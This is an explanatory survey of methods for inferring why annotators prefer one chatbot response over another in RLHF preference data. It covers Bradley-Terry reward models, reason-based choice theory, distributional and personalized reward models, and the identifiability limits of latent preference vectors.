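# Inferring Annotators' Reasons from Pairwise Preference Data

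## Pairwise choices and what counts as a reason

Pairwise preference data record comparisons between texts. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect hundreds of thousands of these comparisons and train their models to write more like the responses people chose. Usually nobody asks the annotator why they chose a response. A line of research now tries to infer the reason from the choices. The reason may be represented as a hidden quantity in a statistical model, a type of annotator, a feature of the text, a written principle or a position on some question. How far this can succeed depends on what the records contain and on what it means to choose for a reason.

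### From choices to a reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its comparisons. A crowdworker hired through an online platform wrote a message asking a model for help with a task, saw two responses, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, typically including about four comparisons. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally, so the final data showed only which response the worker preferred.

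The company deliberately left "helpful" undefined and let the workers use their own intuitions. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". The absence of reasons from the data is therefore partly a design choice, since annotators can give a verdict with one click even when they can't explain it.

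A reward model turns these verdicts into scores. It is a neural network, usually a language model itself, that reads a prompt with a response and returns a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator chooses A is

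P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.3, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score changes no predictions, which is why Fang and colleagues call the scores identifiable (fixed uniquely by unlimited data) only up to an added constant. The formula is also the same whether 0.73 describes one annotator who chooses A 73% of the time or a crowd of 100 in which 73 people always choose A and 27 always choose B.

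Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. If the annotator picked B, the training step narrows the gap between the two scores. The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it so that its responses earn higher scores. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

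Bai and colleagues checked the scores against comparisons outside the training data. When the model had learned from helpfulness data alone, its accuracy rose with the score difference almost exactly as the formula requires. When they mixed in data on harmfulness, the model was slightly under-confident. This is good evidence about how often people will prefer one response to another, but no evidence about why. In one test pair, on how US presidential elections work, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle errors to a plain admission of ignorance. Researchers had written the fluent answer by hand, so it probably differed from anything in the training data. The scores do not show whether the model had learned to reward helpfulness or the detail and polish that usually go with it, and a crowdworker who did not check the facts might have made the same choice. In *What's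 In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that reward models can predict which response a judge will prefer without showing why.

Four datasets recur in the research on those grounds. HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's data, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), but does not show who made which choice. PRISM contains 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people from many countries, who first filled in a survey about themselves and the behavior they wanted from a chatbot. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to the rater's survey answers. LMArena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots and vote. Arena reported more than 82 million votes in June 2026, but researchers work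 with published samples, such as the 140,000 conversations released with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its annotators chose among four responses at a time, and at least ten of them judged responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts. For 44 percent of the comparisons, they explained their choice in writing.

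A dataset cannot reveal a reason if the responses gave no annotator a chance to act on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, the choices will not show this difference. Candidate responses often lack this kind of variety. When the researchers drew four responses independently from a model, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15 percent of prompts on average. Asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent, and Community Alignment uses that method.

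### One choice and its possible reasons

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Response A is 60 words long. It warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these tablets less effective, and it tells the user to ask a pharmacist first. Response B is 250 words long and uses bullet points. It gives the same warning, explains how the drugs interact and lists side effects. It also wrongly claims that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk. An annotator picks A. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses and the choice of A.

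If she also picks the shorter answer in 80 of 100 other medical comparisons, length predicts her choices, but it may not have caused any of them. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to contain more mistakes, and she may be rejecting the mistakes rather than the length. A choice can also have a cause that doesn't predict other choices. If she rejected B because she misread one line, the misreading caused that choice but has no bearing on her next one.

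Researchers differ in how readily they treat what predicts a choice as its cause. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) prompts a language model to extract short phrases such as "likes concise responses" from 33,000 LMArena conversations, and treats the phrases as implicit preferences "that resulted in the binary choices". This is a causal claim, which a conversation and a vote alone cannot establish. Movva and colleagues are more careful, writing that they cannot be sure their features causally affect preference, only that the features correlate with what annotators chose.

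Philosophers use the term "motivating reason" only for a consideration in the light of which someone acts, so a choice can have causes that are not reasons in this sense. Suppose answer A is on the left of the screen and the annotator, late in a long shift, clicks left whenever two answers look about equally good. The position causes her choice, but she does not regard it as a point in A's favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the contrast with a case adapted from Warren Quinn, in which a man who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees nothing good about doing so, seems not to act for a reason.

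Suppose instead that the annotator picked A because she thought, "A worried patient will read this one to the end." She then has a motivating reason, a consideration that counts in A's favor in her eyes and that she acted on. A person can see two reasons for doing something and act on only one, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Donald Davidson. She may find A both more readable and more cautious but have chosen it only for its readability. In that case, a complete list of what she likes about A would overstate her reasons. A motivating reason also doesn't have to be useful for prediction. If the false bullet point about food decided her choice, it was her reason, even if no such mistake appears again in a year of work.

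A reason can rest on a false belief. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what motivates him, her supposed infidelity, from what explains his act, the fact that he believes in it. Similarly, the annotator might reject B because she wrongly thinks it misdescribes how the drugs interact. The supposed mistake is her reason for rejecting B, and her belief in it explains the choice. She can also have a belief about the responses that gives her no reason at all. For example, she might believe that B came from the more expensive model but not care what models cost.

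Beliefs differ from values, the lasting concerns that a person brings to many choices. Two annotators may both want patients to understand their medicines, but one picks A because she believes people skim long answers, while the other picks B because he believes people distrust short ones. It would be wrong to infer opposed values from these choices, and new information about how patients read could bring the two into agreement. An annotator can also hold a value that doesn't favor either response. She may care a great deal that patients decide for themselves, but A and B leave the decision to the patient equally. An annotator can also have a reason for a choice without holding a matching general value. If the prompt had asked for fewer than 100 words, she might pick A for keeping to the limit without caring about brevity in general.

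A reason can also mean the justification an annotator gives when asked. She may write that A was "more accurate" when she checked no facts in either response and went by the tone. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) calls this "ex post rationalization": a person claims to have acted on reasons that would have justified the choice, when other reasons moved her. The paper describes this as pretence, but people also misreport their reasons in good faith. The justification may even be sound, if A really is more accurate and accuracy does favor it, though that is not why she chose it. An annotator can also have a clear reason and give no justification because nobody asks for one. More than half of the comparisons in Community Alignment have no recorded justification.

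A rubric is a set of criteria for judging responses, often written by those who commission the work. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into harmful behavior and then choose the more harmful of two responses. Someone who did not know about this instruction would conclude that the workers prefer harmful responses, when presumably they chose them because the task called for it. A criterion can also appear in the rubric without affecting the workers' choices. Anthropic told workers on the helpfulness task that lying is not helpful and that they should reward only honest responses, yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Perhaps honesty did not influence those choices. Or perhaps the workers cared about honesty and thought the links were real, in which case honesty was one of their reasons but a false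 belief led them to misapply it. PRISM shows that annotators can have reasons without a rubric, since its designers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good.

### A formal account of choosing from reasons

Standard decision theory starts from preferences and does not ask where they come from. Franz Dietrich and Christian List set out to supply the missing step. In their theory a preference has two ingredients. One is the set of properties that matter to the person at the moment of choosing, which Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, call "motivationally salient" and write as M. The other is a weighing relation, a ranking of bundles of properties. To compare two options, ignore every property outside M, see which bundle each option has left, and look up which bundle ranks higher:

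In state M, A is at least as good as B exactly when the set of properties in M that A has ranks at least as high as the set of properties in M that B has.

Let S stand for "short" and T for "thorough", and let A have only S and B only T. Suppose the annotator ranks the bundles {S, T} > {T} > {S} > {}, where {} is the empty bundle. Even with this ranking fixed, her preference between A and B depends on which properties she attends to. If she attends to both, she compares {S} with {T} and prefers B. If she attends only to length, she ignores B's thoroughness, so she compares {S} with {} and prefers A. If she attends to neither, she is indifferent.

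Two axioms support this picture. According to one, a person is indifferent between options that share all the same salient properties. According to the other, if new properties become salient but neither option has any of them, the preference between the two stays as it was. Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences in all her possible states of attention satisfy both axioms exactly when one ranking of bundles generates them all. (The proof needs a condition on those states: if two of them are possible, so is the state that contains only what they have in common.)

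In a simple special case, each property has a fixed weight and the person adds the weights. A weight of 2 for T and 1 for S reproduces the ranking above. Methods that fit one weight per feature assume this case, but the general theory does not require it. For example, brevity could count in favor of an answer that includes the warning about blood pressure but against one that omits it. No single weight for brevity would then describe the annotator correctly.

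The theory also shows that a single choice of A reveals little about the annotator's reasons. An annotator who ranks thoroughness above brevity picks A if she doesn't think of thoroughness. Another, who ranks brevity higher, picks A after considering both. The dataset records the same choice for each, but a reminder to check for thoroughness would change only the first annotator's choice. Dietrich and List acknowledge that their model has more freedom than the standard one. It yields testable predictions only with some assumption about which states of attention are possible, which circumstances bring them about, or how the person ranks the bundles. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into no more than eight levels of preference. Because a preference dataset doesn't measure attention separately, inferring reasons from it requires such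 an assumption, whether stated or not.

The properties a person considers may even change from one pair to the next. Dietrich and List imagine three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a Hybrid that is big and green. If a buyer considers a different two properties for each pair, she can prefer the Beetle to the Hybrid, the Hybrid to the Hummer and the Hummer to the Beetle. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, and Fang and colleagues name cyclic preferences as a basic limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. When fitted to equal numbers of these three choices, the model gives all three cars the same score, so its scores can't distinguish a buyer with a definite reason for every choice from one who doesn't care which car she gets.

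Dietrich and List's theory is looser than the philosophers' usage on one point, because it allows a person to focus on properties "consciously or otherwise" and does not require that she have access to her own ranking. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) extends the theory to properties of the context as well as the options, and the left side of a screen could be one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter view, influential but disputed, that to act for a reason a person must take something to speak for the act. Critics point to people who angrily smash an appliance that won't work and see no good in doing so. The stricter usage is safer for preference data. Without it, any habit that affects an annotator's choice would be treated as something she believes counts in favor of a response.

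### Three tests for an inferred reason

Suppose a method has looked at the annotator's choices and returned the reason "shorter". One can check it in three ways.

The prediction test checks whether a reason predicts choices that the method has not seen. Researchers might fit the method to 100 of one annotator's comparisons and have it predict her next 50. The share it predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy. The test needs no new data if the dataset shows which annotator made each choice, as PRISM and Community Alignment do. HH-RLHF does not, so researchers can use it only to test how well a reason predicts the pooled choices of all annotators.

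In the intervention test, an editor changes the supposed reason and checks whether the choice changes. Here, the editor cuts B to 60 words while keeping every claim, including the false one, and shows the pair to the annotator again, or to similar annotators if she would remember it. If B now wins, length made a difference. It is difficult to remove 190 words without changing anything except the length. The test also requires new comparisons, which cost money.

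In the recognition test, researchers ask the annotator whether the inferred reason is what she took to count in A's favor. This test comes closest to the definition of a motivating reason, but it also depends most on her memory and candor. A fair version would mix the inferred reason with plausible decoys, since few people will deny having chosen the more accurate answer. The test cannot be run on HH-RLHF because the public data do not identify the annotators. For Community Alignment, the written explanations allow a rough substitute.

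The annotator's choice of A shows how the results can come apart. Each row below supposes a different truth about her.

| Reason the method returns | What is true of her | Predicts new choices? | Changing it changes the choice? | She recognizes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is shorter | She reacts to mistakes, which are commoner in long answers | Yes | No | No |
| A is on the left | She clicks left in near-ties, which are rare | Hardly | Yes, in a near-tie | No |
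| A has no bullet points | Bullet points put her off without her noticing | Yes | Yes | No |
| A is more accurate | She goes by tone, which in her batch has nothing to do with accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| A lacks the false claim about food | She spotted the claim, and nothing like it comes up again | No | Yes | Yes |

The row on bullet points deserves the most attention from anyone who builds these methods. That result would hold up on a held-out dataset and in a controlled experiment, and it gives a developer everything needed to forecast or steer her choices. It would still be false to report that she considers bullet points a fault in medical advice. Even a reason that passes every test may need a better description. If "shorter" predicts her choices, shortening B reverses this one, and she agrees that length was the point, she may still have meant that a worried patient would read A to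 the end. In that case, she would reject a short answer written in dense medical language.

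## Reasons as hidden variables in a reward model

A reward model receives only a prompt and a response, but an annotator's choice can depend on much more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the choices but does not reach the model. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the objective she was judging by, the day of the week and random error in her judgment. An annotator's reason is thus only one kind of hidden context.

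In their notation, a response a has the score u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and varies from choice to choice. A dataset that omits z shows only how often a beats b on average, across all the people, instructions and moods behind the choices. The methods in this section try to recover z or at least detect its effects. A recovered z may predict the choices well without being any annotator's reason for them.

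### What a single score does with disagreement

Suppose a developer ignores z and fits an ordinary reward model to everyone's choices at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model then ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over all responses b of P(a over b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any response. Under these conditions, the model scores response *a* higher than response *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat this as a case of developers applying a voting rule without having chosen one.

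The rule counts how often people prefer a response and largely ignores how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would mostly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 10, mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 units per user. But responses that mention it lose four comparisons out of five, so the reward model learns to give them lower scores.

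*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which hardly anyone likes the winning response. Readers of three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths. The first three rows give each type's scores.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
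| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The last row follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. When a medium summary is compared with a short one, type A and type C readers each score it 1 higher and pick it with probability 0.73, while a type B reader scores it 3 lower and picks it with probability 0.05. The average probability is 0.503. It is the same against a long summary, so the medium length wins both comparisons although its average score is the lowest of the three. The margin is tiny because these readers choose noisily. If each of them always picked the summary with the higher score, the medium one would win two comparisons in three.

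In that noise-free case, a single reward model can match the pooled choices perfectly, with scores of 0, 0.69 and 0 for short, medium and long summaries. These scores are also proportional to those of type C. Someone who inferred a reason from the fitted model would conclude that people find medium summaries best, but only a third of readers do, and the two types with strong views disagree.

The ranking can change even when no reader changes her mind. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of reader disagree about two responses, and a third response appears rarely. When the third response's share of the sampled responses rises from 2 to 4 percent, the first two swap places, because a Borda count averages over opponents and one of the two beats the third response more often than the other does. Shirali and colleagues work mainly with direct preference optimization, a method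 that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they note that the same points apply to RLHF. The Borda count also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants her favorite to win may vote against its strongest rival even when she likes the rival better than the other response on the screen, for a reason that can't be found in either text.

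### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to replace the single score with a distribution, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability of a choice becomes

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92 percent of the time. If both are 2, a wins only 64 percent of the time. A second version puts probabilities on a fixed grid of possible scores. The spread stands for hidden context and not for a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

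To measure how much the hidden context matters, they compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. They tried this on HH-RLHF, where they knew of one hidden variable, since annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The version with means and standard deviations gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The grid version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the combined data shows that both versions detected the mixture without any label for it. But their values for the helpfulness data differ by 0.26, so a single r² does not measure how much annotators disagree, and r² is mainly useful for comparisons within one version.

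Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the spread helps against jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful reply higher in 25 percent of cases. A grid model that ranked each response by the bottom of its score range did so in 13 percent, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points.

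The method gives only a partial account of annotators' reasons. A wide range of scores shows that something unrecorded affects how people judge a response, but not what it is or whom it affects. The model also draws the two responses' scores independently, so it doesn't capture how they are related. In the noise-free summary example, it could learn that a third of readers love short summaries and a third love long ones, but it would fit the choices equally well if some readers loved both.

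### A vector for each annotator

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) goes further by estimating z separately for each person. Beyond what ordinary training requires, the method needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator. It can't be used on the public HH-RLHF data, which lacks this record.

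The method starts with a handful of an annotator's past choices. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding. An encoder network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison, pools the results across comparisons, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z, which is now a list of numbers. The mean is the best guess about this annotator, and the variance shows how uncertain the guess is. The program draws a value of z and attaches it to the embedding of a new response a, and a small network uses the two to compute a score r(a, z). The Bradley-Terry formula then applies as before, with the difference r(a, z) − r(b, z). The same response can therefore score high for one annotator and low for another.

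Training has to fit the encoder and the reward network together. The direct approach would be to maximize the probability of the recorded choices averaged over every possible z, but nobody can compute that average for a neural network. Poddar and colleagues instead maximize a quantity that never exceeds the logarithm of that probability:

average over annotators of [ E log P(choice | z) − KL( q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z) ) ]

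The first term rewards accurate prediction. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice, averaged over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The second term penalizes q for differing from p(z), a fixed distribution that describes an annotator about whom nothing is known. If p is a standard normal distribution, the penalty for one coordinate with mean m and variance s² is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every annotator. A more confident estimate, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, has a penalty of 2.3, so training favors it over the zero-penalty output only if it raises the first term by more than 2.3.

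Poddar and colleagues tested the method on language data in two settings. In *Pets*, two users rank four kinds of animal. They agree on the best and the worst but disagree about the order of the middle two. The other setting uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response on several attributes. One user always picks the more helpful response and another the more honest one. A harder version has four users, each judging by one attribute. The researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a model that used the same scores for every user could do little better than guess. The table gives the accuracies in percent for models built on GPT-2, a small language model.

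| Data | Ordinary reward model | Distributional preference learning | Variational Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pets*, all pairs | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| *Pets*, disputed pairs only | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

With the larger Llama 2 model, accuracy for two users was 76.4 percent. The method still outperformed the ordinary model when the researchers flipped a quarter of the choices used to infer z. When they flipped half, those choices carried no information about the user, and the method did no better than the ordinary model. In the two-user data, the inferred vectors formed clusters that matched the users.

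Every user in these experiments was simulated. The researchers wrote a rule such as "pick the response with the higher honesty score", generated choices from it and checked whether the vectors separated one rule from another. The results show that the method can find a consistent difference between users if one exists and the embeddings contain it. They are weak evidence about human annotators, who may follow no fixed rule. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data from diverse users as a key limitation.

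The latent vector z can also end up carrying no information about the annotator. The penalty term is lowest when the encoder ignores the annotator, and training sometimes settles there, a failure known as posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a check that swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each of a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. If z carries information about preferences, its mean should move to the mirror-image position, but in a collapsed model it barely moves. A check of this kind should come before any attempt to interpret z, because a collapsed model still predicts the choices on which most people agree.

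### Ideal points and shared directions

A flexible network that takes z as input can represent almost any difference between annotators, which makes the differences it learns hard to interpret. Two other families of models restrict the form these differences can take.

The PAL framework (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the ideal-point model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in some space of responses, and the closer a response is to that point, the better it scores. Take the two answers about ibuprofen, one of 60 words and one of 250, and suppose only length matters. An annotator whose ideal is 100 words is 40 words from the first and 150 from the second, so she tends to pick the first. She would also pick the 60-word answer over a 10-word one. A model that gives her one fixed weight for length cannot represent both preferences,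 because a weight that favors 60 words over 250 also favors 10 over 60.

PAL trains a network to map responses into a space with many dimensions, none of them chosen in advance, where responses that people find more different are farther apart. It learns a small number K of prototype points and represents each annotator's ideal point as a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Adding a new annotator then requires learning only K weights, not fitting an ideal point from scratch. A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can want brevity in medical advice and length in a short story.

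Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of a Reddit summary dataset built so that a majority of users prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8 percent of the choices of users in the training data and 91.6 percent of the choices of new users after ten comparisons each. An earlier personalized method reached 91.0 percent for the first group but only 55 percent for the second. The reason PAL recovered, summary length, was one that the makers of the dataset had built in.

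A little algebra connects ideal points to the other family. For lengths x and y and an ideal length t, the model compares squared distances:

(y − t)² − (x − t)² = y² − x² + 2t(x − y)

The term y² − x² is the same for every annotator, and an annotator's ideal only multiplies the difference in length. An ideal point therefore acts like a set of personal weights on the dimensions of the space, apart from the shared term.

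Low-rank reward models start from such weights. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) write annotator i's score for a response as

rᵢ = wᵢ₁R₁ + wᵢ₂R₂ + … + wᵢₖRₖ

where R₁ to Rₖ are reward functions that all annotators share and the weights belong to annotator i. The name comes from the table one would get if every annotator scored every response. For 1,000 annotators and 10,000 responses, it has ten million entries. With eight shared functions, 8,000 weights and 80,000 shared scores determine them all. This is how film-recommendation systems fill in ratings that a viewer never gave, and it allows a model to learn about a new annotator from few comparisons, since the shared functions stay fixed.

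*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each shared function as scoring "a distinct preference style", such as conciseness or formality, so a person's weights can be read as a list of possible reasons. It criticizes earlier low-rank methods for estimating each person's weights as a single point with no measure of uncertainty. That uncertainty matters when attributing reasons, because five comparisons might yield a weight of 0.6 on conciseness when anything from 0.1 to 0.9 would fit about as well.

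### What happens with real annotators

Differences between simulated users are built in by design. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for individual directions in two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They split each annotator's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, and any loss of accuracy shows how much the deviations contributed.

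On Community Alignment, fitting a personal deviation for each annotator had no detectable benefit. The 200 sampled annotators had a median of 225 comparisons each, and removing the deviation changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. Even annotators with more than 250 comparisons showed no gain. For new annotators, fitting a deviation to five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 percentage points worse. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one annotator predicted that annotator's choices no better than a direction fitted to another annotator.

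A null result like this could mean that the method cannot detect differences between annotators, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on differences they had planted. Among 60 synthetic users with known tastes, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When they injected an artificial preference into the PRISM embeddings, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent with the same amount of data per person. The method can therefore find strong, consistent differences when they lie along directions in the embedding. They do not rule out weaker differences or ones that the embedding encodes in another way. For example, annotators might have firm personal reasons that apply only to certain prompts, and these would not add up to one direction.

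Their comparison also casts doubt on the earlier results. In their tests, LoRe reached 99.5 percent accuracy on its training comparisons but 61 percent on new ones, below the 64 percent of the reward model it started from. Bose and colleagues had published higher figures, but according to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose's group has since confirmed privately that a bug in the released data preparation affected those figures. A model that has memorized its training data still assigns weights to every annotator, and those weights would look as much like reasons as the weights of a model that predicts new choices well.

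### Directions without names, and names for directions

All of these personal models require records of who made which choice, at least during training. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller et al., 2026) removes this requirement. Its method, P3L, works on recordings of simulated machines, such as a robot arm in a kitchen, instead of texts. It embeds each recording, subtracts the rejected one from the chosen one in every comparison, and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. A new user then answers some comparisons, and P3L gives more weight to directions that better predict the answers.

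In the kitchen with four possible tasks, P3L predicted 72 percent of new users' choices without annotator identities and 78 percent with them, compared with 52 percent for Variational Preference Learning. But robots trained on scores from the version without identities completed the user's preferred task in only about 5 percent of attempts, compared with 66 percent for the version with identities. The users were again simulated, and each had a single goal.

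The anonymous version also learns less from the crowd than its description suggests. Principal component analysis depends on the product of each difference with itself, which stays the same if the chosen and rejected recordings are swapped. The choices can affect the directions only through the average difference, which the standard procedure subtracts and which may be close to zero in a crowd with opposed goals. The anonymous encoder does not use the choices either. The directions therefore mostly describe how the recordings differ from one another, and the evidence about what anyone wants comes from the new user's answers to questions.

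After finding directions, researchers still have to work out what they mean. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this problem for shoppers and film viewers in an Amazon paper, *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. They assume that a user's embedding is approximately a sum of a few "behavioral modes", such as dog lover or new parent, from a long list. They estimate the list and each user's share of each mode with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from as few components as possible. A language model then names each component based on the users who score highest on it.

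On synthetic shoppers with 75 planted modes, the autoencoder recovered 73 from the embeddings of a trained recommendation model. On purchase records from 5,027 American consumers, the named components helped find people who had recently become parents or moved house. Those who ranked highest had reported the event about five times as often as consumers in general. The study didn't include comparisons of chatbot responses, so we don't yet know whether annotators' vectors decompose as cleanly.

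Even where the names are apt, they describe people more than they explain choices. "New parent" describes a customer, but her reason for buying diapers is that her baby needs them. The language model gave the name "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster" to one of the components that best distinguished viewers of *Jurassic Park*. That component may predict very well what these viewers will watch next, but few of them would give low quality as a reason for liking the film.

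### Why a coordinate is not yet a reason

Low-rank models have a deeper problem that better naming cannot fix. Suppose two shared functions score responses for brevity (b) and warmth (c). Ann's weights are (1, 0), so her score for a response is b. Ben's are (0, 1), so his is c. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new shared functions are g = (b + c)/√2 and h = (b − c)/√2, Ann's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and Ben's become (0.71, −0.71). Ann's score is now 0.71g + 0.71h, which still equals b, and Ben's is 0.71g − 0.71h, which still equals c, so the model makes the same predictions about every response.

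In the first version, Ann cares about brevity alone. In the second, she appears to have two concerns, one that she shares with Ben and one on which they take opposite sides. Further comparisons can't favor either version, because both always predict the same choices. Eldagla and colleagues state the general result for their model. If V holds the shared directions and w a person's weights, then for any invertible matrix M, replacing V by VM and w by M⁻¹w leaves the training objective unchanged. Variational Preference Learning has a similar ambiguity, since the reward network can learn to undo a rotation of z, and rotation leaves a standard normal prior unchanged.

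Researchers can add rules that narrow the possible sets of shared functions. Principal component analysis requires perpendicular axes and orders them by variance, which usually leaves one solution. LoRe and PAL do not allow negative weights, which excludes Ben's −0.71. But if every annotator is a moderate mixture, one can often move the corners of the space inward without making any weight negative, so several sets of shared functions remain possible. Sparse autoencoders favor solutions that describe each person with few components. Each rule assumes something about how people's concerns are organized, and annotators' choices alone cannot establish that the assumption is right. The assumption can greatly affect the result. In Kozaczuk and colleagues' synthetic test, the planted modes overlapped, and principal component analysis, with its perpendicular axes, recovered at most 9 percent of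 them.

The number of dimensions is easier to determine than the axes. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) suggests looking for the point at which extra dimensions stop explaining much, which rotation does not change. Rotation also leaves a person's complete scoring function unchanged, as it did Ann's b. For this reason, Eldagla and colleagues interpret only whole directions (the one the population shares and those of individual users), not single columns of V.

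Whole directions are hard to name as well. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population's direction in Community Alignment with eleven named concepts. To locate each concept in the embedding space, they had a language model write texts that did and did not display it. The location depended on which model wrote the texts, and the differences were larger than the alignments they were trying to measure. So a direction might appear linked to warmth with one model's texts but not with another's. An annotator could help by saying whether, for example, a response's warmth counted in its favor, but only after someone has translated the direction into words.

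## Reasons shared by types or clusters of annotators

Many annotators make too few comparisons to support a detailed model of each person. One remedy is to assume that annotators fall into a few types and that everyone of a type shares one scoring function. Ten annotators of the same type with 20 comparisons each then provide 200 comparisons for fitting one function. Types also avoid the rotation problem of low-rank models, because each type has a complete scoring function. Saying that one type picks long answers because its members want detail, or that another picks short ones because its members are in a hurry, goes beyond what the scoring functions show.

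### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models

In a mixture model, each annotator belongs to one of K types, but the dataset does not show which. Type k makes up a share pₖ of the population and scores responses with its own function rₖ. Suppose that in comparison j annotator i chose response aᵢⱼ over bᵢⱼ, and write σ(x) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The probability of everything the annotators chose is then

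L = ∏ᵢ [ Σₖ pₖ ∏ⱼ σ( rₖ(aᵢⱼ) − rₖ(bᵢⱼ) ) ]

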